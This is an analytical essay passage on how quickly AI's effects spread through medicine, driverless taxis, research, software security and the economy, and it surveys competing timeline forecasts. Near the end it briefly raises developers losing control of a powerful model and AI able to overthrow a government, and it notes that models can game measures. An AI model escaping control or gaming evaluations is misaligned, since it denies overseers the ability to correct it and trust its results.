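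Proving that AI works in medicine also takes time. Swedish researchers led by Kristina Lång randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. The last women joined in December 2022, and by 2023 the researchers knew that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. They could not tell whether it missed dangerous cancers until early 2026, because they had to wait two years to see which women developed a tumour between screenings. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed one.

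When such a tool does come into routine use, its effect can be large. Bick and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and others in which AI roughly doubled the number of scans each radiologist read per month, with no change in patients' death rates.

### After the sepsis model failed

Epic's sepsis tool is a diagnostic program that avoided these gates. Epic supplied it as part of its records system, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on without outside review. An independent University of Michigan study of about 38,000 hospital stays found in 2021 that the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It raised an alert for 18% of all patients but caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom doctors had been slow to treat, the ones it was supposed to help.

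In 2022 Epic revised the model to stop using antibiotic orders as an input and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. That September the FDA said that software predicting urgent conditions such as sepsis should count as a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised the first AI diagnostic for sepsis, made by the Chicago company Prenosis.

Some of these programs seem to help. At five hospitals that used a different system, developed at Johns Hopkins, patients whose doctors confirmed an alert within three hours had a death rate about a fifth lower than those whose doctors took longer. The study did not randomly assign doctors to respond quickly, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

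### Driverless taxis

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's won. In 2007 six vehicles completed a course in a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the contestants and began its own self-driving car project, now called Waymo, in 2009.

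Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, fifteen years after the first self-driving cars crossed the desert. Arizona required little beyond a declaration that the cars complied with the law. California required separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and a second agency decided whether the company could charge for rides. Waymo could not sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023.

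Regulators can suspend permits they have granted. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' rival service, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, partly because it said Cruise had held back video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Waymo's paid rides grew quickly once it had its permits, from about 10,000 a week in mid-2023 to 100,000 in mid-2024 and more than 400,000 by early 2026. At that point it served Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. In February 2026 it admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in late 2025. Both services were still far smaller than Uber, which was handling around 40 million trips and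 deliveries a day.

Proving that the cars are safe is hard for the same reason that detecting a rare side effect in a drug trial is hard. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three used earlier, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a single death before anyone could be fairly confident that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million by September 2025. Regulators and researchers therefore use injuries, which are much more common, as a kind of surrogate endpoint. Waymo's own analysis found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers on similar roads. The company chose where its cars drove, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

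The service still needs maps, depots, chargers, cars and often the cooperation of local officials in each new city, so it can't launch everywhere in a day as a chatbot can.

### The regulator's own staff

Only about 1% of FDA staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025, according to Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer. The Decoder reported that the share was above 80% by April 2026. That is nearly twice the share of American workers who use AI at all.

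The agency had advantages that most organisations lack. Its leaders wanted staff to use AI and supplied an internal tool, Elsa, that helps read, write and summarise documents. The agency was both buyer and user, so it did not need an outside regulator's approval. The 2025 layoffs also left more work for the remaining staff. Makary's officials said that in early pilots, some administrative tasks fell from ten days to 20 minutes.

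Several employees were less impressed, and told CNN in the summer of 2025 that Elsa regularly made up studies and misrepresented real ones. Walsh acknowledged that it could make things up, as other language models do. A reviewer who asks it for evidence about a drug therefore has to look up every study it cites, which uses up some of the time it saves. The agency has published how many people use Elsa regularly, but not how often they miss its mistakes.

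## How the slowest steps limit the overall speed

Suppose a drug takes 14 years from idea to approval, with 4 years for discovery and 10 for trials and review. If AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take 10 years. Doubling the speed of trials and review instead would save more time, cutting the total to 9 years.

The possible gain is larger if the process is measured from an earlier point. In McNamee and colleagues' sample, the median time from the take-off of research on a drug's target to the drug's approval was 36 years, and about 28 of those years came before the first clinical trial. Removing those 28 years would make the whole process more than four times as fast. AI could not remove all of them, because some of that time went on laboratory experiments that cannot be sped up.

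### More drugs, but no sooner

AI could also raise the number of candidates. Suppose 500 enter trials each year and one in ten succeeds, so regulators approve 50 new drugs annually. AI then designs ten times as many candidates, equally good on average. Approvals can eventually rise to 500 a year, but each drug still takes ten years to get through trials and approval. For those ten years, patients get only 50 new drugs a year, from candidates already in trials.

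| | Before | Ten times the candidates, enough hospitals | Ten times the candidates, hospitals for 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates starting trials each year | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| New drugs a year, first ten years | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New drugs a year after that | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Candidates waiting after five years | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |

For a patient with a particular disease, extra candidates do shorten the wait. In the earlier example of one candidate a year, eight-year trials and a one-in-ten chance of success, the first approval came after 17 years on average. If ten candidates entered trials each year, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten worked, and the average wait would fall to eight and a half years, close to the eight-year minimum set by the length of the trials.

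Hospitals and regulators would struggle to handle ten times as many candidates. Every 100 ordinary candidates need about 25,000 phase III patients, so 5,000 candidates a year would need 1.25 million. Reviewing one new drug takes about four FDA staff a year, so 500 successful applications a year would need 2,000 staff, compared with 200 for 50 applications.

In the last column of the table, hospitals can take only 1,000 new candidates a year, and the queue grows by 4,000 a year. A candidate that joined the back of the queue after five years would wait 20 years for its first trial. In practice, companies would test the most promising candidates first. If AI could pick out 1,000 with a one-in-five chance of success, those trials would produce 200 drugs a year instead of 100. When trials are scarce, predicting better which drugs will work is therefore more useful than finding more candidates.

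### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this kind of limit. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. If that part takes up a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If nine hours of a ten-hour program can be split among processors, ten processors cut those nine hours to 54 minutes, and the program finishes in 1.9 hours, 5.3 times as fast. With 100 processors it is 9.2 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining hour cannot be split. For the drug that takes 14 years, the share that can be sped up, *f*, is 4/14, so the whole process can be at most 1.4 times as fast.

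Amdahl's law describes how long it takes to do the same job. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people who get more processors usually run a bigger job, such as a more detailed simulation, in the same time as before. The part that processors can share usually grows with the job, while the rest stays about the same, so throughput rises more than Amdahl's formula suggests. The same applies to drugs, where a company that could discover them instantly might test several at once instead of finishing one a little sooner.

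### Jones's model of AI in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a field would advance on the same budget if AI improved. He treats research as a large set of tasks divided between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. The speedup depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and θ (theta), a number that measures how strongly a weak task holds back the others.

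θ determines how the results of the separate tasks combine into progress:

progress = (average of each task's output raised to the power θ)^(1/θ)

If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and high output on one task makes up for low output on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smaller numbers. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one rises a millionfold. The ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises to just under 2. Amdahl's law describes the same case. If a job has two equally long steps and one becomes instant, the job takes half as long.

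Jones's main examples use θ = −1. He assumes that machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending, roughly the share of research budgets not spent on people. For example, a laboratory might spend $12 million a year and finish one project every 12 months. If it divides its budget as well as it can, each kind of work takes the same share of the time as of the money, so machine tasks take 4 months and $4 million, and human tasks take 8 months and $8 million.

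Now suppose the machines do their current tasks instantly and at no cost. The laboratory saves those 4 months and can spend the $4 million on people instead. With 50% more staff, the remaining 8 months of work take 5.3. The laboratory is then 2.25 times as fast as before, and improving the same machines can't make it any faster.

AI does only some of the work that machines do. If it does half of that work, the infinite improvement in AI removes 2 months and frees $2 million, and the freed money makes everything else a fifth faster. Overall progress is then 1.44 times as fast.

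Much larger gains become possible when AI also takes over work that people do. If all the machines are infinitely good and take over 25% of the human tasks, 6 months of human work remain. The laboratory can spend $12 million on that work instead of $6 million, so it takes 3 months, and progress is 4 times as fast. If machines take over 90% of the human tasks, less than a month of human work remains and the laboratory can spend 15 times as much on it, so progress is 225 times as fast.

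The table also applies Jones's formula to less extreme machines. "As good as now" means that machines do the tasks they take over as well as they do their current ones.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Machines ten times as good | Machines infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
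| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

Progress speeds up more if machines become ten times as good and take over a quarter of the human tasks than if they become infinitely good but take over no human tasks. Jones calls AI "transformative" if it makes progress ten times as fast. At θ = −1, machines cannot do this until they take over about half of the human tasks, however good they are.

The factor of 225 applies only if every machine in the laboratory, including the centrifuges, becomes infinitely productive. If half of the machines' original work stayed as slow as it is now, the factor would be 18. Jones therefore expects the effects to differ widely between fields. In mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, a highly capable AI could greatly speed up progress. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, he thinks the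 gain could be modest.

Even a 1.44-fold increase in productivity growth would matter a great deal if it lasted. Growth of 1.8% a year makes people about 15 times as rich after 150 years, while 2.6% a year makes them almost 50 times as rich.

### Where the model may fail

The results depend heavily on θ. If it were −0.5 instead of −1, the limit of 2.25 would rise to 3.4 and the limit of 225 to 3,375. Jones's value comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared research teams' success with their members' records in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Teams performed more like their weaker members than their strongest ones. θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study compared people, not machines, and a slow experiment may hold back a project more or less than a weak co-author does.

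Jones also notes that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times faster. This is good evidence that speeding up a narrow set of tasks brings limited gains, but much weaker evidence about AI that takes over many different tasks, including choosing which regression to run.

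The model is probably too optimistic. Jones assumes that money speeds up human work in proportion, so that 50% more staff finish in two thirds of the time. If the 8 months were a trial in which patients had to take a drug for 8 months, the extra $4 million would not shorten it, and the laboratory would be only 1.5 times as fast instead of 2.25. His multiples also describe the first jump in speed, and the gain shrinks over time if ideas get harder to find as a field advances, as seems to have happened in computer chips. A jump in one field also does little for the whole economy if other fields stay slow, because cheap software can't replace the other things people need.

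In another respect it may be too pessimistic, because its list of tasks is fixed. AI can do a task faster or take it over from a person, but it can't make the task unnecessary. But researchers often speed up a slow step by replacing it. The makers of mRNA vaccines, for example, used a technology that needs no cell lines. If AI found a reliable surrogate for heart attacks in a disease that lacks one, a blood test after three months could replace a three-year wait for events.

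New tools can also create new tasks. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that physicists now have far more computing power, but people still do a large share of the important work. Checking AI's output is one such new task, and many users have found that it takes a lot of time.

### What limits intelligence, according to Amodei

Jones opens his paper with Dario Amodei's question of how much, and how quickly, being smarter helps with a task. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argued that such AI would not transform the world within days, and listed five things that would hold it back.

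Greater intelligence alone cannot speed up every step. Cells divide and animals age at the same speed however clever the scientist studying them is, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People impose limits too, for example through laws on clinical trials or their reluctance to change their habits. Finally, no amount of intelligence can change physical limits such as the speed of light.

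Amodei thinks that these factors will severely limit AI at first, but that it will gradually find ways around most of them. It might develop laboratory tests that replace animal studies, design instruments that collect the missing data, or help reform the trial system. He regards only physical laws as absolute limits, and thinks the main question is how soon AI will overcome the others.

His best argument that intelligence is scarce comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also notes that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, but this could equally reflect the money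 and talented students that scientists attract after a first success.

CRISPR also took years to become a treatment after the initial discovery. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could direct it to cut any chosen stretch of DNA, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. An AI that had the idea in 1990 could have saved two decades, but getting from the idea to an approved treatment might still have taken many of those 11 years.

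Intelligence can shorten a series of experiments by reducing the number needed. Suppose a team needs eight rounds of cell and animal studies, each lasting three months and building on the one before, which takes two years in total. A better designer might need only three rounds, or nine months. Amodei accepts that some rounds are unavoidable, but expects AI to run a huge number of projects side by side.

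Amodei and Jones disagree less than it may seem. In Jones's model, getting around a limit usually means that machines take over more human tasks, so the dispute is about how quickly the share of tasks done by machines can grow. Amodei's AI would run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. If it tells a technician to run an experiment, that work is still a human task and still limits the speed.

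Robots are not yet close to doing most physical work at a reasonable price. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices kept falling at the past rate, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%. This matters because Jones's model counts a task as automated only if a machine does it more cheaply than a person would. But AI might make robot prices fall faster, and a laboratory where a machine repeats the same movement thousands of times suits robots much better than most workplaces do.

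For drugs, the limits that people impose may matter most. Anthropic, Amodei's company, writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on better science.

### Where the work piles up

If AI speeds up one step and people do the next, work should pile up between the two. People who build AI tools for research expect this to happen in science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, names checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. A longer list of ideas need not be a problem if scientists can tell which to test first.

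Office workers already report something similar. The Los Angeles Times article *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who use digital tools at work. They estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours a week checking its output, correcting mistakes and rerunning requests. Glean, which sells workplace AI, sponsors the institute that published the survey.

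According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents that work with an employee at Anthropic spend about 80% of each session waiting for that person to give instructions or approve something. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would make such a session only 1.25 times as fast. Employees get around this by running several agents at once, which raises throughput without making any one session much shorter. By August 2026, these agents were working six times as many hours as the people directing them.

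Software security has the best-documented backlog. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an AI model called Mythos to find flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. The company calls human review "the rate limiting step".

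Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of fixes by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the counts differ because the higher figure, 629, includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither is neutral. Even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no fix.

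The gap was also widening, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| In Anthropic's records | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is to become a duplicate, a flaw that someone has already reported. Part of the sudden rise may come from Anthropic updating its ledger in large batches.

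Anthropic has tried to get around the shortage of reviewers by sending some reports straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers asked for every report. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out without an independent check. This moved the backlog of unchecked reports to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of a batch of 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe a security flaw and the other six described minor ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

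Checking flaws more thoroughly before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project confirmed each flaw and attached evidence before contacting anyone, and maintainers fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. More staff help too. In an earlier update, Anthropic wrote that the security company Palo Alto Networks had put more than five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies can pay engineers to do the work. Attackers can still use the flaws until customers install the fixes.

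## How soon AI's effects will arrive: the competing answers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Dario Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give dates in between. These forecasts differ partly because they are for different events. A model could outdo every researcher in a laboratory long before it changed how a tax office works. The forecasters also disagree about whether AI will spread the way earlier technologies did.

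### Decades

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods are improving fast. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily quickly, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use.

AI is adopted slowly where errors are dangerous. The two researchers compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used the design behind today's chatbots. AI also learns more slowly from practice when mistakes can hurt people. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving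 and so produced better data, but this took more than twenty years because the cars couldn't practise freely in traffic. Adoption within organisations takes longer still because much of what staff know is unwritten, and AI has to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

The weak point of the historical argument is that an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. An AI that can write new procedures, rebuild old software and train staff might remove much of the delay that David found in factories. Narayanan partly accepts this. In a July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He does not expect any laboratory milestone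 to suddenly put everyone out of work. He also described a final stage, adaptation, in which organisations and whole industries restructure around the technology. He thinks this will take decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

The "unless" is a large concession, because it makes the forecast depend on what happens inside a few companies. The claim that adaptation takes decades is also based on only a handful of past technologies, and historians disagree about why the best-known one, factory electrification, took so long.

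Other critics object to the word "normal". In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal", even if it takes decades. Narayanan answered that normal does not mean mundane, a point he and Kapoor had already tried to clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, treats the label as rhetoric. The word does suggest that people should get used to the technology, but that is a separate matter from how fast it spreads.

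### "Not infinitely fast"

Amodei thinks AI will take time to spread, but much less than any earlier technology did. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026, he described fast exponential growth in what models can do, followed by a fast exponential spread through the economy. He was 90% sure that within ten years companies would have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and he had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would take one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at most. If the hunch is right, that would put the trillions between 2028 and 2034.

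His evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow a little in 2026. At a tenfold yearly rate, $10 billion in January would have reached about $68 billion by the end of October, when Anthropic's actual run rate was about $81 billion. Growth slowed late in the year, with the third quarter's 47% increase equivalent to a little under fivefold a year.

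Amodei's example of the remaining friction is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A developer can start using it at once, but in a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, someone has to justify spending $50 million, and managers have to plan how 3,000 developers will get it. Small start-ups therefore adopt such tools many months earlier, although he said some large firms now take shortcuts in procurement.

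Patel asked why, if Amodei was so confident, Anthropic did not buy far more computing power. Amodei replied that data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to order long before he knows what he can sell. For example, he could order $1 trillion of computing a year for the end of 2027, expecting revenue to grow tenfold a year for two more years. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion and the company would go bankrupt. The amount he is willing to buy probably shows his uncertainty better than his stated dates do.

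Amodei's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and he says this came true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the prediction "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 comes true at about 6%, though it predates the evidence of November 2026. Amodei also sells the product whose growth he predicts. He says his dates are hunches and that being wrong by a year or two would not surprise him.

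### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Patel told Amodei that diffusion is "cope", a story people tell when a model cannot do something. He had argued earlier on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that large companies were failing to transform their work with AI because it was hard to get ordinary human labour out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy.

Patel's main argument, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is a comparison of AI with a new employee. Companies hire people all the time, and a skilled immigrant can be useful in a new economy almost immediately. An AI with human abilities should be easier to bring in, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and learn from other copies of itself. It would also be less risky than a new hire, because the company could test one copy before ordering more. Employers worldwide pay people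 about $50 trillion a year. In August 2026, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was running at about 0.2% of that, which Patel would attribute mostly to what the models cannot do.

Patel argues that the missing ability is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. A company could train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs consist of many such small judgements that change from day to day. People learn them from a few corrections. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why models do not. Training stores what a model knows in its weights, the numbers that connect its artificial neurons, and new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. Companies therefore update the weights in large batches, and a chatbot's weights do not change when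 a user corrects it. In December 2025, Patel thought that human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years. Amodei told him that Anthropic might solve the problem within a year or two, and that most of the economic value does not depend on it.

Some delays clearly have other causes. Americans use generative AI at work far more than Italians do, although both have access to the same chatbots, and few diabetics got the AI eye examination even after the FDA authorised it. Patel could reply that these are tools, whereas his argument is about AI that can do a whole job. That is fair, but it means nobody can test his argument properly until such an AI exists.

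In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (November 2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said "at least the better part of a decade". His view of current models had not changed, but he shortened his forecast because of progress in mathematics, where AI took about two years to go from failing school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions.

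Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best. Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel answers that mathematicians want new concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want a better training method and can measure whether they have one. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot work as his video editor. He expects narrow progress in AI research to produce the general abilities AI still lacks.

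### The case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged in February that progress had run at about two thirds of the pace in the scenario. Soon afterwards, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

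In the latest and largest change to the forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

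Their main evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined set of tests until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's contribution would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts gave a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

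Lifland and colleagues turned that figure into dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

All but one of these methods depend heavily on a few uncertain numbers. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's estimate of 1.9 could range from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI still accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its contribution would be a gain of 8% to about 150%. METR said the 80% was a guess. It also removed the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change from the public version. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so they may miss the skills that matter most in research.

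Patel's critics made the same point. Cindy Wu argued on X that the hard part of building general AI is defining a measure that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it was not trained on, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he had funded, which found that better training data explained more of the progress since 2019 than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and he sees no reason AI could not do that work.

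Other forecasters expect the same change but disagree about when it will come. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a plan.

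### A tool or a worker

If AI remains a tool, firms have to learn to use it, and the history of computers and motors is a good guide. If it becomes a worker, it can do much of the adapting itself. Patel's comparison of AI to a new employee is a strong argument that AI won't need the months a newcomer takes to become useful, but a weaker argument that firms won't need to reorganise. A new employee takes a job designed for a person, and a firm that filled its existing jobs with AI would be doing roughly what the Taftville mill did when it connected a motor to its old shafts. Narayanan uses the same history to argue that "drop-in replacements" for workers will disappoint.

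The comparison has limits, because wages are a much larger cost for most firms than power was for a mill. If an AI could do a job for a tenth of the salary, a firm would save a lot of money before it redesigned anything. But however capable the AI was, someone would still have to answer for its mistakes, and employees who expected to lose their jobs would have no reason to explain how they do them, as the owners in Sialkot found with the new cutting die.

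Today's slow adoption cannot settle this disagreement, because today's models are not yet workers in Patel's sense. If a model could learn on the job about as well as a person and firms still needed many years to benefit from it, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about why adoption is slow.

### Laboratories that use their own inventions

An AI company can adopt its own models very quickly, because it employs the people who use them and needs no agreement from customers or regulators. According to figures Patel collected, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

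If AI can speed up AI research, its first large effect happens inside the AI companies, before anyone else has bought anything. This is a problem for the claim that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Most of what the research produces is a better model, which then has to go through the same legal reviews, budgets and trials as the last one. In an interview that Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel asked Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Part of the answer may be that revenue, unlike laboratory progress, depends on people outside the companies.

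Some dangers can also arise in the laboratory, before any customer adopts a model. Developers could lose control of a powerful model, or a rival country could steal it. According to Patel, Christiano sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

### Whether the rules will bend

Approval times depend partly on how much delay people will tolerate. Regulators and governments hurried the Covid-19 vaccines because delay was visibly killing people and closing businesses. Attempts to speed up approval without that pressure, such as the FDA's stalled voucher programme, have been less successful.

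Pressure can also tighten rules. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new limits on trading, including automatic pauses. In his Seoul talk, Narayanan warned that if people simply accept that AI will do their work, the political backlash will be stronger than today's. Amodei's forecast depends on rules and procedures loosening in many places at once. Loosening seems more likely inside companies, which lose money while they wait, than in courts or hospitals.

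### If thinking were free

The table gives a rough range for the delay that would remain in each of five fields if AI could do any amount of expert thinking instantly and at no cost, while laws, bodies and buildings stayed much as they are. The ranges come from reasoning about past cases and are not forecasts.

| Field | What would still take time | Before first real use | Before widespread use |
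|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | checking by computer, confirming the problem was stated correctly, understanding | hours to weeks | months to a few years |
| Software | approval inside organisations, budgets, training | minutes for one person, up to a year for a large organisation | 3 to 15 years |
| Office work | responsibility for mistakes, staff agreement, redesign of jobs | weeks to 2 years | 5 to 20 years |
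| Medicines | recruitment, follow-up, review, payment | 1 to 10 years | 5 to 25 years |
| Physical infrastructure | permits, materials, construction | 1 to 5 years | 10 to 30 years |

In mathematics, almost nothing delays the use of a new result. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per question, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. Once a computer has checked a proof and people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, anyone can build on it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, immediately settled the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it.

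Understanding a proof takes longer than relying on it. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude cut the computer-checkable proof of the hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone reading 500 lines a day would need 95 years to finish the first version and about five months to finish the second.

Software has no such natural check, and one person can use a new program within minutes, but a large organisation takes longer. At the insurance company described earlier, AI that did the thinking for free could cut 14 weeks of legal and security reviews to a few days. The company would still wait 34 weeks if it kept its yearly budget and eight weeks of training, just as long as if it had run the old reviews while waiting for the budget. To shorten the wait further, it would have to change how it approves spending. Wider use would come faster if new firms without old procedures took customers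 from established ones, but that has usually taken more than a decade.

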